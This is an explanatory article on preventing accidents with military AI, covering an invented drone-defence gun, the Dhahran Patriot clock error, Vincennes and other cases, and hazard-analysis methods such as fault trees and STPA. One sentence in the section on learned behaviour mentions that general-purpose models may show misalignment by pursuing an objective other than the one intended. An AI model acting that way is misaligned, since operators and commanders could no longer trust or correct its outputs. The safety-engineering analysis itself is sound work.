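# Designing safeguards into military AI against accidental and compounding failures

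## What an accident with military AI is

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in sensor data, recommend targets, help write plans and, in some weapons, choose what to shoot at. An accident with such a system is harm that the people who built, ordered or operated it did not intend. The harm may come from a software fault, from how people use the system, or from how several systems interact.

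In an invented case, an air base defends itself against drones with a gun. Radar and a camera track whatever flies near the fence, AI software labels each object friendly, hostile or unknown, and the gun fires at the hostile ones unless its operator presses a stop button. One evening, one of the base's own drones returns with a new sensor pod mounted underneath, and the software labels it hostile. The operator has about five seconds to stop the gun but spends them looking at a second screen, and the gun fires. The wreck lands beside a fuel truck and injures two mechanics.

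In late February 2026, a US military laser in Texas mistakenly shot down a "seemingly threatening" drone that belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, as Funk and Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press. According to the trade site DroneXL (2026), the mistake happened because the border agency had not told the military that it was flying there. If so, better recognition software might not have helped.

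In the invented case, the accident is the injuries and the loss of the drone. The *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to an accident, existed a few seconds earlier, when the gun was loaded and free to fire and its list of hostile aircraft included a friendly one. If the operator had pressed the button in time, or the burst had missed, the same hazard would have ended in a *near miss*, an event that could have become an accident but did not. A near miss can come from the same fault as an accident, and it lets people learn about that fault with far less harm.

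In the United States, the official term for the firing itself is an *unintended engagement*. The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) defines the term in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which sets policy for weapons that act partly or wholly on their own. The definition covers force used against "persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend" as targets, as well as collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. So an unintended engagement can occur even when the gun shoots at a real enemy drone, if the shells carry on into the village behind it. The wording may change because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026, but no new text appears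 to be public as of early December.

"Accident" is a broader term than "unintended engagement". If a supply program sends the wrong blood type to a field hospital and patients are harmed, that is an accident, even though the program used no force against anyone. Counting only unintended engagements can also be misleading, because a gun that never fires has none. The directive avoids this problem by defining the minimising of failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job.

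### Accidents, attacks and misuse

Deliberate misuse is fairly easy to distinguish from an accident. If the base commander orders the gun to fire on a civilian airliner, a person in charge of the system intended the harm. An ordinary enemy attack is also easy to distinguish, because the enemy who flies a bomb into the hangar intends the damage, and the gun has at most failed to prevent it.

It is harder to say what counts as an accident when an enemy provokes the error. Suppose an enemy drone slips in close behind the friendly one, the radar merges the two into a single object, and the gun destroys the wrong aircraft. The enemy wanted that result, but nobody on the gun's side did. The Department of Defense's directive does not separate such cases from other failures. Its list of causes includes human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals). In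 a June 2026 letter, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Department balances rapid adoption against the risk of foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm.

By the definition above, a provoked error is an accident that an enemy helped cause. Classifying it this way is also more useful, because many of the same safeguards apply to provoked errors and other accidents. A check that holds fire when radar and camera disagree may save the friendly drone whether an enemy's trick or a dirty lens caused the disagreement. But an enemy, unlike a chance fault, looks for a system's weakest point, so a low error rate in peacetime is poor evidence of a low rate in war.

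### The kinds of system concerned

The directive defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". The base-defence gun fits this definition even though its operator can stop it, because the directive counts such a weapon as an operator-supervised autonomous system. If the base changes a setting so that the gun waits for the operator to select each target, the same hardware becomes semi-autonomous, since the categories depend on the operator's role and depend little on technical sophistication. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the more popular phrases. A person who selects the targets is "in the loop", one who watches and can halt the weapon is "on the loop", and when the weapon needs neither, the human is "out of the loop".

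A weapon can therefore cross the line without any new engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, but its operator reportedly still makes the final decision to strike. In a harder case from the same article, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which the directive would accept as a target selected by a human. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives and the drones hunt for single tanks in the area, it is no longer clear that a person chose those targets.

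Weapons that attack with nobody in or on the loop remain rare. The Congressional Research Service described them in March 2026 as not yet in widespread development, and Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed offensive ones. But Israel's Harpy, a drone that has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably meets the American definition of such a weapon, and Ukrainian intelligence has said the same of the V2U, which Russia deployed in 2025. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that the great majority of drones in Ukraine still depend on a human pilot. The AI on board does narrower jobs, such as steering towards the pilot's chosen target after the radio link drops.

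*Decision-support systems*, which analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a person who decides, are far more common. The main American one, Palantir's Maven Smart System, had more than 100,000 users in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). According to an official cited by Steckler, image recognition raised the number of targets that staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war in Iran, or roughly 340 a day. At 5,000 recommendations a day, a hypothetical error rate of 1% would put 50 wrong recommendations in front of people every day.

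General-purpose models like Claude answer questions and write text or code on almost any subject, and the most capable ones of their time are called *frontier models*. US military staff can use several of them through the GenAI.mil portal, which opened in December 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the Department's 3 million personnel had used it and about half a million were using such tools nearly every day, according to an official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Another official gave a higher number that week, reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). Staff had also built about 100,000 agents, programs in which a model carries out a multi-step task. The Department launched the portal partly to help with back-office work, where a bad summary of a travel policy injures nobody. But it also plans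 to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, where they may make the same kind of mistake when summarizing information about an enemy's position.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor feeds and selects targets is a weapon system in its own right. The classification matters because Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. A strike on the wrong building does the same harm whether a machine chose the target or an officer accepted a machine's suggestion.

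### Learned behaviour and written code

If an engineer writes the gun's labelling software by hand, one rule might label an object hostile when it flies faster than 30 metres a second and sends no friendly identification signal. Even if the rule is bad, anyone who can read code can work out how it will label a drone that nobody has built yet. If the rule causes an accident, an engineer can find the line of code and change it.

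A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, instead gets its behaviour from training on examples. It is a long chain of multiplications and additions containing millions of adjustable numbers, or *weights*. The engineers begin with arbitrary weights and a large collection of pictures that people have labelled. A training program puts a picture through the network, compares the network's label with the human one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this a very large number of times. In symbols, the network computes a label f(x, w) from a picture x and the weights w, and training searches for the w that makes the average error over the collection as small as possible.

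That procedure deals only with pictures in the collection. The engineers rely on new pictures being similar enough to the old ones for the same weights to work. They often are, but the picture of the drone with a pod under its belly was not. The engineers could not have foreseen the wrong label by reading the program, because the code that runs a trained network only does the arithmetic. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, which nobody can yet read as a full set of rules, so someone has to test the network on a picture of a drone with a pod to learn how it will label one.

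Steckler recounts how US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. A human guard would have found a moving box suspicious. More training data would help with such gaps, but it is hard to get for wars. The self-driving car company Waymo has data from over 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, and no military has anything similar for terrain it has not yet fought on. Attempts to fix a system can also make it worse. When developers trained autonomous vehicles on data from crashes, the vehicles swerved so violently to avoid collisions that they caused more of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that some chance of unexpected behaviour always remains, and that existing techniques for making AI more robust tend to solve one problem while causing another.

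Hand-written code is not necessarily safe either, since large conventional programs also behave in ways their authors did not expect. But engineers can inspect a change to hand-written code, and they lose that ability with a trained network. Retraining may slightly alter every weight, and comparing the old weights with the new will not show whether the gun still recognises the drones it recognised last month. General-purpose models have the same problem on a larger scale, because their users can ask them anything. They may also show *misalignment*, the pursuit of an objective other than the one their developers or users intended.

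### Three ways harm arises

The gun's mistake, as told so far, is a *single error*. One component gave one wrong answer, and the harm followed directly.

In another version of the story, a hostile drone and a friendly one cross paths two kilometres out, and the tracking software swaps their identities. The labelling software receives the friendly drone with the hostile one's history, and so leans towards labelling it "hostile". The program that ranks threats moves it to the top of the list because it appears to have been hostile for so long. The operator then reads a line of text describing a confirmed enemy that has been under observation for 40 seconds. No step after the first added any new evidence, yet each made the mistake look better founded. This is a *compounding error*, an early mistake that later steps of the same task build on and enlarge. Agents that work through long tasks are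 also exposed to it, because each step starts from the previous step's output.

In a *cascading failure*, a failure in one system causes failures in others. Suppose the gun reports its kill to a network that links several bases. Software at the neighbouring bases registers an attack and lowers its threshold for labelling an object hostile. A jammer switches on automatically and cuts the radio links of friendly drones, which drift off course and so look more like intruders. Two other guns open fire. Each system may be working as designed, and a test of any one alone would have found nothing wrong.

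A chain of failures can also include people and governments. CSET describes how cascading effects from a failed system could set off accidental escalation between states in a crisis, and how bad information from an AI system could lead leaders to escalate inadvertently.

### The people involved

Five roles recur in making and using such a system. In the invented case, a person in any one of them could have prevented the injuries.

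The *acquisition official* buys the system for the government and writes down what it must do. If the requirements for the gun leave out friendly drones with new equipment, nobody later in the process has a contractual duty to consider them. The *contractor* is the company that builds the system, and its engineers choose the training pictures. Here they had only pictures of the base's drones as they left the factory. The *tester* tries the system out before it enters service and reports how it performs. A tester who flew every trial at noon, with clean drones, would honestly have reported good results.

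The *commander* decides where and when to use the gun and under what rules. Under the Department of Defense's directive, the most senior commanders are to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and operator training. This is hard for a commander who never learns that the trials took place at noon. The *operator* runs the gun during the shift. The operator is the only one of the five present when the software makes its mistake, and has about five seconds to compensate for what the other four overlooked.

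## Why safeguards must be decided before the software is built

The operator of the base-defence gun has only five seconds to catch its mistake, but the acquisition official had months to prevent the accident. The official could have done so by requiring that every friendly drone carry a radio tag and that the gun never fire at an object sending the tag's signal. Before the gun is built, this means adding a sentence to the contract and an antenna to the design. After delivery, the contractor has to fit receivers to finished guns, rewrite the firing software and repeat the trials. Until that work is done, the base has to either switch the gun off or keep using it with the fault.

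The radio tag is a *safeguard*, a feature of a system or procedure that makes an accident less likely or less harmful. The argument for choosing safeguards early is that they cost more to add later, so many are never added.

### How late feedback leads to accidents

*Machine Failing* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024) looks for the causes of military accidents in how the United States buys software. The country has usually used the *waterfall* model, in which the buyer writes the requirements, the contractor designs and writes the software, testers try it out, and the military puts it into service. Each step begins when the one before it ends, so operators mostly don't see the software until near the end, when changing its basic design would mean starting again.

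According to Ding, this leads to accidents in three ways. First, screens and controls may confuse users. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, recalled an early control panel for the Patriot air defence missile: "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army had already paid for the panel, so soldiers had to use it. Second, some faults stay hidden because engineers do not know how soldiers will use the system. Third, some faults remain even after people find them, because by then repairs are too slow and expensive.

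The use of outside contractors makes this worse. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), a book on safety engineering, traces the most serious software problems to communication between the expert who knows what a machine should do and the software engineer who writes the code. Before an accident in a chemical reactor, nobody had told the programmers that the water valve must open before the catalyst valve, and they apparently assumed that the order did not matter. Their code worked as they intended, so better programming would not have helped.

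### Where the 70 to 90 percent figure comes from

To support the focus on early decisions, Ding says that 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety are made during concept development, the first stage of a project. The article attributes this figure to one study of military aviation mishaps. Its endnote cites a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition by Frola and Miller and page 51 of Leveson's book, but that page discusses how organisations drift towards risk and does not contain the figure.

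The same range appears in Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), but the footnote there cites an older source, William Johnson's 1980 book *MORT Safety Assurance Systems*. Leveson also applies the range to more of the project, covering both concept development and the writing of requirements. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) applies it to those two stages plus architectural design. NASA's wording is otherwise so close to Leveson's that it cannot count as a second measurement.

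The range has stayed at 70 to 90 percent while the period it describes has changed from one stage to two to three. A measured percentage would have changed with the period. Leveson gives no method for counting the decisions, and it is hard to think of a good one, because choosing to build an automatic gun and choosing the colour of its stop button would each count as one decision. The figure is best treated as an old rule of thumb among safety engineers.

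Leveson's book describes a study by Lutz of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system, rather than from mistakes in turning the requirements into code. The sample is small and covers only hand-written software, but a trained network seems just as exposed to the problem. Its training pictures partly serve as its requirements, so a collection without a single drone carrying a sensor pod has the same kind of gap.

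### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery meant to protect the area never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted that count into seconds by multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form because its digits repeat forever, as those of one third do in decimals, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits. According to Florida State University, it stored 0.099999905 instead of 0.1, so the calculated time fell short by about 0.0000000954 seconds with each tick.

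By the time of the attack, the battery had been running for about 100 hours. At ten ticks per second, that is 3.6 million ticks, so an error of 0.0000000954 seconds per tick adds up to about 0.343 seconds.

A slow clock need not spoil the prediction, which depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times carry nearly the same error, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of it. Skeel (1992) explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to the software, but not in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the full error of a third of a second remained.

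The radar used the result to place its *range gate*, the only patch of sky in which it looked for the missile again. A timing error shifts the gate by the error multiplied by the missile's speed. The distances in GAO's report imply a speed of about 2,000 metres a second, but the report gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles an hour (1,676 metres a second). The table shows the shift at both speeds.

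| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 1,676 m/s (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The Patriot could no longer track a Scud once its range gate had shifted by 50 percent, which GAO says happened after about 20 hours of running. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so after 100 hours it was about five times that limit, whichever figure for the Scud's speed is right.

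The Patriot's designers had expected it to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and had to intercept missiles that flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the radar's range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The office released corrected software five days later. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but it did not say how long was too long, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery that long. Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, according to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). It reached Dhahran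 on the 26th, the day after the attack.

Ding attributes the Dhahran failure to the gap between Army users and software contractors, and concludes that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. GAO's account only partly supports that explanation and hardly supports the conclusion. The officials who misjudged how soldiers used the Patriot worked for the Army, and they could have prevented the failure by specifying in their message how many hours was too long to run the system. An early safeguard would also have worked, such as an original requirement for a warning light after eight hours without a restart or for a week-long test run. Nobody would have needed to foresee a war against Scuds to include either requirement.

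### Three accidents and an airlift

Ding relies mainly on four longer cases. In the earliest, on 3 July 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which tracked aircraft and paired them with weapons, had correct data showing that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter would.

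Ding traces this partly to the display, which didn't show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, asked for that indicator in the 1970s, but RCA left it out. The crew therefore had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper, and they had about four minutes between first seeing the aircraft and deciding to fire. Jaffe's managers had some good reasons for refusing. The display had little space, more numbers might have overloaded the crew, and the shape of the radar beam made the rate hard to calculate. They also pointed out that the Navy had never asked for it. Someone with the right experience did raise the problem before the software was finished, but early feedback does little good if nobody with authority has to act on it.

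A different fault may also explain the wrong report. According to Kristen Dotterway's 1992 thesis, the airliner first had the track number 4474. Aegis automatically switched it to 4131, the number another American ship had given it, and then assigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Aegis did not alert the crew to the change. Crew members who asked about 4474 would have received the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which really was descending.

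When the Patriot returned to war in Iraq in 2003, it shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Ding counts all three as friendly fire by the Patriot, a quarter of its 12 engagements, although in the third the Patriot was the target. The system was poor at recognising the radio signals that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. Training exercises had already revealed this, and a Pentagon advisory panel later wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the problem. Testers had also found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles that home in on radars, but the Army neither corrected this nor taught operators about it, and those who shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether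 to fire.

The Patriot case is Ding's strongest, because people knew about the faults before anyone died. The Army's own research also moved toward Ding's view. The Army Research Laboratory began by studying whether Patriot operators were alert enough, and ended by warning against blaming them for design concepts that had been wrong from the start.

In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned across the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. About an hour earlier, the captain had put the navigation system into backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards and let several stations on the ship take over the steering. He habitually used this mode, partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions. After he switched modes, the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. They had touch screens instead of mechanical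 throttles, so they could not feel a lever's position.

The designers had not consulted the Navy's specialists in how people use equipment. Crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls when the Navy surveyed them after the collision, and someone could have asked them in 2008, when the Navy announced the contract. The touch screens also conflicted with existing Department of Defense standards, so the project had early guidance that it did not follow.

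The contrasting case is the airlift from Kabul in August 2021, which evacuated more than 120,000 people. The US Air Force scheduled the flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house unit that develops software in short cycles and shows each version to users. The software began to fail when the operation outgrew its capacity. Within 12 hours the team had made several repairs, testing them on a separate copy of the software while liaison officers passed on what users needed. Kessel Run had replaced a programme to modernise the Air Force's planning software that Lockheed Martin began in 2006. After ten years, that programme had still involved users very little.

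The Kabul case shows that a team in close contact with its users can repair software quickly. It is weaker evidence that such a team can prevent accidents, since the software did break down. Ding acknowledges that the stakes were also lower than with a missile. A scheduling error might have sent an aircraft off without a tanker to refuel it and forced it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers.

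### Two rival explanations

*Normal accident theory* holds that some systems will have accidents whatever their owners do. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It applies to systems that are both complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and *tightly coupled*, meaning their parts are linked so directly that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. An organisation running such a system needs central control, because there is no time for discussion, but it also needs the people closest to the machine to make decisions, because only they can see what is happening. It cannot fully do both. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. In 1966 a piece of metal fitted as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke loose and blocked the coolant,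 and part of the core melted.

*High reliability theory* is more hopeful. It is based on studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that have few accidents. The researchers credit leaders who put safety first, constant learning from mistakes and near misses, backups for people and equipment, and front-line staff who are allowed to act on their own judgement.

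Each theory explains something in Ding's cases. The Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 looks like a normal accident. When several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track, which probably led to the shootdown. This fault would have been hard to discover during development. The McCain collision fits high reliability theory better than Ding's summary suggests. The crew were exhausted and undertrained on the system, and their fleet was understaffed. A rested crew who knew the controls might have avoided the tanker even with bad touch screens.

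Both theories have weaknesses. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard altogether or loosen the links between parts. They also argue that the model organisations of high reliability theory were never tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. The high reliability researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain can postpone a landing.

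According to Leveson's book, even the lowest-ranking sailor on those carriers may stop a landing, but may not order one. This works because an aircraft that breaks off its approach flies away into nearly empty sky. The sailor doesn't need to know the wider situation, since the designers of the procedure have made sure that stopping a landing is always safe. The gun's operator has no choice that is always safe, because pressing the stop button saves a friendly drone but lets a hostile one through.

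The three theories therefore conflict less in practice than they first appear to. If tight coupling causes accidents, designers have to loosen it. If good crews prevent accidents, designers have to give them information they can read and an action that is safe to take. Ding similarly argues that bad software development can produce systems too complicated for even a good organisation to run safely. Training and rest still matter, but they cannot make up for a missing indicator during a battle.

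### How far four cases can decide

Ding chose three accidents that other scholars had already explained with the rival theories, so they are a fair place to look for what those theories missed. The best evidence dates from before the accidents, so hindsight could not have shaped it. Government auditors finished their interviews about Aegis in March 1988, four months before the Vincennes fired. They found that crews in trials could predict roughly when and from which direction test threats would come. Jaffe's account of the argument at RCA is more open to hindsight because it comes from a 2023 interview, about half a century after the argument.

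But Ding's cases cannot show how much the waterfall model raises the risk. All three accidents involved waterfall projects, and the one success did not. The sample has no waterfall projects that ran for years without an accident and no iterative projects that ended in one, and comparing the methods would require both. The waterfall model was also the American military's usual way to develop software, so most accidents with its software would have involved waterfall projects even if the method did no harm. Every case is American, which Ding explains by access to records and witnesses.

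In several of these cases, a person or test found a specific fault early enough to fix it, but the fault was still there when people died. That is reason enough to ask, for any new system, who will hear about such a fault and whether they will still be able to do anything about it. The cases are not enough to estimate how many accidents early safeguards would prevent.

### Responsibility by design

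The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched in 2023, reaches a similar conclusion from law and ethics. Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) argues that developers should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage and maintain it throughout the system's life, a principle it calls "responsibility by design". The Commission extends this principle to institutions such as armed forces and uses it to make recommendations for states and industry. It warns that fast innovation, driven by private investment and military demand, often undermines safe practice.

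Ding wants operators to reach the designers in time, whereas the Commission also wants designers to ask which uses would be lawful and who would answer for a mistake. Working out who answers is partly a technical problem, because an investigator trying to find out why the gun fired needs a record of what the sensors detected, how the software labelled it and what the operator's screen showed. The Patriot of 1991 had no built-in recorder. External recorders existed, but American commanders refused to connect them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Israelis did use them, and their data revealed the clock error.

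The principle is a view about how states ought to act, so it adds no new evidence that early safeguards prevent accidents. It does help correct a possible misreading of Ding, that listening to operators is enough. Operators may be happy with a gun that is easy to use but fires too readily, and the people in the village behind the target will have no part in designing it.

### What can be said against it

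Designers cannot foresee how soldiers will use a system in war. The Patriot's designers planned for a different continent and different targets from the ones it met, and Leveson's book mentions an F-18 fighter lost after it got into a position that its engineers had assumed was impossible. Use is even harder to predict for an AI system that people can ask to do almost anything. This would be a decisive objection to choosing safeguards before the software is built if those safeguards depended on listing every cause of failure in advance.

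Many safeguards can be designed without knowing what will cause a failure. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship. A rule that a gun holds fire when its radar and camera disagree also applies whether the cause is a new sensor pod or a dirty lens. The argument is weaker for weapons than for ships, because a gun that holds fire too often may get people killed, whereas a lifeboat rarely makes things worse. Someone still has to estimate how often the sensors will disagree in combat, and that estimate may be wrong.

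Another objection is that iterating works better than specifying requirements early, and Ding would partly agree. Ding argues against fixed requirements and for short cycles with frequent feedback, and rejects the view, held by some Department of Defense managers, that the strictness of the waterfall model makes software safer. If nobody can write good requirements at the start, deciding safeguards before the software is built may look like the mistake Ding describes.

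The conflict mostly disappears if a project decides at the start what must never happen and leaves open how to prevent it. Leveson's book gives the example of automatic train doors, where one constraint is that the train must not be able to move with a door open. Engineers can write that down on the first day and then change the sensors, motors and software as often as they like. For the gun, the constraint might be that it never fires outside a fixed arc of sky. But the layout of the operator's screen should change every time operators find it confusing.

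Iteration also creates risks. The error at Dhahran did not cancel out because programmers had put an improvement into only part of the program. Retraining a neural network can damage abilities that worked before. Kessel Run could learn from an outage because nobody died in it. If a team waits for the gun's first mistake before deciding on a safeguard, that mistake may injure two mechanics. Even Ding doubts that continuous delivery without written requirements would suit nuclear command and control.

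The hardest objection to answer is that delay kills people. The Department of Defense's AI strategy of January 2026 ranks moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The objection has force, since a base with no gun may lose people to drones every month while engineers perfect the gun's safeguards. Dhahran also supports it, because the corrected software existed nine days before the Scud struck, and faster delivery might have saved 28 people.

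Whether a safeguard is worth the wait depends on numbers that a general ranking leaves out. Suppose, for illustration, that the gun saves one life every two months and that adding the radio tags delays it by two months. One person then dies because of the delay. Suppose also that without the tags, the gun's accidents would kill one person every 20 months, and that the tags would prevent 60 percent of those deaths. The tags would save 0.03 lives a month, so they would need about 33 months of service to make up for the delay. If the war ended within a year, fielding the gun at once without the tags would have saved more lives. Over ten years of service, the tags would save between three and four lives, compared with the one lost to the delay.

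If the base can instead have the gun now and the tags later, there is little reason to wait, provided that the tags do arrive and do not cost much more by then. The evidence on late changes matters most here. Kessel Run made its repairs in hours because it had already built a place to test them and a channel to its users. Each software change to the Patriot in 1991 meant shutting the battery down for at least an hour or two. A military that wants to field AI quickly and correct it afterwards has to build that ability early as well.

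The risks also differ by use. For a chatbot that summarises travel rules, moving fast is probably right, because mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. For the gun, the 2003 Patriot is the more relevant precedent. The Army fielded it with a known weakness in telling friend from foe and had not fixed that weakness by the time the war began.

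## Finding the ways a system can cause harm and ranking them

A *hazard analysis* is a search on paper for the states in which a system could hurt someone and for whatever might put it into those states. Engineers can begin one as soon as they have sketched the design. The base-defence gun is simple enough to illustrate the whole procedure.

The gun's radar picks up anything flying within three kilometres, and tracking software joins the echoes into a path for each object. A camera turns towards each object, and the neural network, or *classifier*, labels it. Suppose friendly drones carry the radio tags and the gun has a receiver for them, so the software takes any tagged object off the target list. The remaining objects appear on the operator's screen.

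The label usually arrives when a drone is 750 metres away, and the gun opens fire at 600. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers those 150 metres in five seconds, which is all the time the operator has to act. The stop button holds fire for ten seconds, after which the gun can fire again, so that nobody leaves the base undefended by mistake. The base's own drones fly past the gun about 20 times a day. Fuel trucks park near the fence, and the village beyond it is within range of the shells.

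### Losses and hazards

The analysts begin with the *losses*, the outcomes they want to prevent. For Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a loss can be anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, including failure of the mission. The gun has three:

- L1: someone on the base or in the village dies or suffers an injury.
- L2: the gun destroys a friendly aircraft.
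- L3: a hostile drone that the gun should have stopped damages the base.

Without L3, the best gun would be one with no ammunition. The next step is to work out which states of the gun could lead to these losses in the worst surroundings:

- H1: the gun is free to fire while its target list includes a friendly or civilian aircraft (L1, L2).
- H2: the gun is free to fire while people are in its line of fire (L1).
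- H3: the gun cannot fire while a hostile drone is within reach (L1, L3).

"Classifier error" is not on the list because it is a cause, and naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. Leveson and Thomas also advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe", which is too vague to check. Each hazard can be reversed to give a design constraint. H2, for instance, becomes the constraint that the gun must not be free to fire while people are in its line of fire. H1 and H3 require a tradeoff, because holding fire prevents one and can cause the other.

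### Starting from broken parts

The older methods of finding causes ask what could break. A *failure-mode table* goes through the parts one at a time.

| Part | How it could fail | What would follow | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt covers the lens | The classifier labels a blurred picture | H1 or H3 |
| Tag receiver | It loses power | Friendly drones seem to have no tags | H1 |
| Stop button | A contact corrodes | Pressing it does nothing | H1, H2 |
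| Aiming motor | It jams | The gun cannot follow a target | H3 |

A *fault tree* works in the other direction. The analyst writes one bad event at the top and lists its possible causes below, joining them with "and" if the event needs all of them and with "or" if any one is enough. The gun shoots at a friendly drone only if the classifier labels the drone hostile, the receiver misses its tag, and the operator fails to press the button in time. Suppose the chances on each flight are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 2. Multiplying them gives 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.000005, or five shootings per million flights. With 7,300 flights a year and a gun that always hits its target, the base would lose a drone about once every 27 years. Without the tags, it would lose between three and four a year.

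Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the causes are independent. A sensor pod could create a common-cause failure by both confusing the camera and blocking the tag's antenna. If the pod causes each error half the time, the chance on that flight is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight. An analyst could add the pod to the tree, but would have to think of it first. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, object that fault tree analysis doesn't help analysts decide which events to include.

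### Starting from unsafe commands

Leveson and Thomas describe a US Navy test in which a pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as planned. The software was designed to choose a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead, even though no part of the aircraft had failed.

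System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which came out of Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding ways a system can cause harm. Analysts draw the system as a hierarchy of controllers. With an automated gun, for example, the commander sets rules for the operator, the operator can stop the software, and the software aims and fires the gun. Each controller sends commands down, receives information back, and acts on its own model of the situation, which may be wrong. The analysts then work out when each command could lead to a hazard.

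| Command | Not given | Given | Too early or too late | Ends too soon or lasts too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire (software) | A hostile drone is within reach (H3) | The target is a friendly drone with a blocked tag (H1) | The burst begins once the target is in front of the fuel trucks (H2) | The burst continues after the target falls, towards the village (H2) |
| Stop (operator) | A friendly drone is on the target list (H1) | The target really is hostile (H3) | The operator presses after the first shells have left (H1) | The stop lapses while a friendly drone is still in range (H1) |

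The last step is to ask how each entry could come about. The bottom right one could happen when the operator stops the gun to save a friendly drone that is flying home slowly, at 15 metres a second. When the stop expires ten seconds later, the drone is 150 metres closer and still on the target list, so the gun fires. A search for broken parts would miss this, because the button, the timer and the software all worked as designed. At this stage, the designers can easily fix the problem by making the stop apply to the object until the operator releases it.

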